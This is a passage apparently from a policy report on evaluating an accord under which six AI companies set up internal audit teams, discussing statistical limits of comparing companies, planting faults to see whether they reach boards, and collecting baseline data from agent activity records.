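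Comparing whole companies would be weaker. If three companies started audits early and three started late, the strongest possible result would be that all three early companies improved more than all three late ones. Even that would happen by chance 1 time in 20 if the audits had no effect, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The calculation also assumes that the starting dates are random, but a cautious company might start early and reduce its risks in other ways at the same time, as cautious banks may do when they promote their risk officers.

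Companies will probably also interpret the accord differently. Some may let the board committee appoint and dismiss the head of the internal team, while others leave this to the chief executive. Researchers could plant the same faults in both kinds of company and count how many are reported to the directors. Six companies are too few for a precise answer, but researchers could still identify a company whose directors hear about almost none of the faults.

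An outside body should collect the data, because rivals may not want to show one another their failures. Crowell & Moring warn that even the regular meetings the companies agreed to hold on safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. The companies would also need figures from before the audits began, and they have little time to collect them because the teams are due by 31 December. They could still reconstruct figures for autumn 2026 from records of what their agents did, provided nobody deletes those records.
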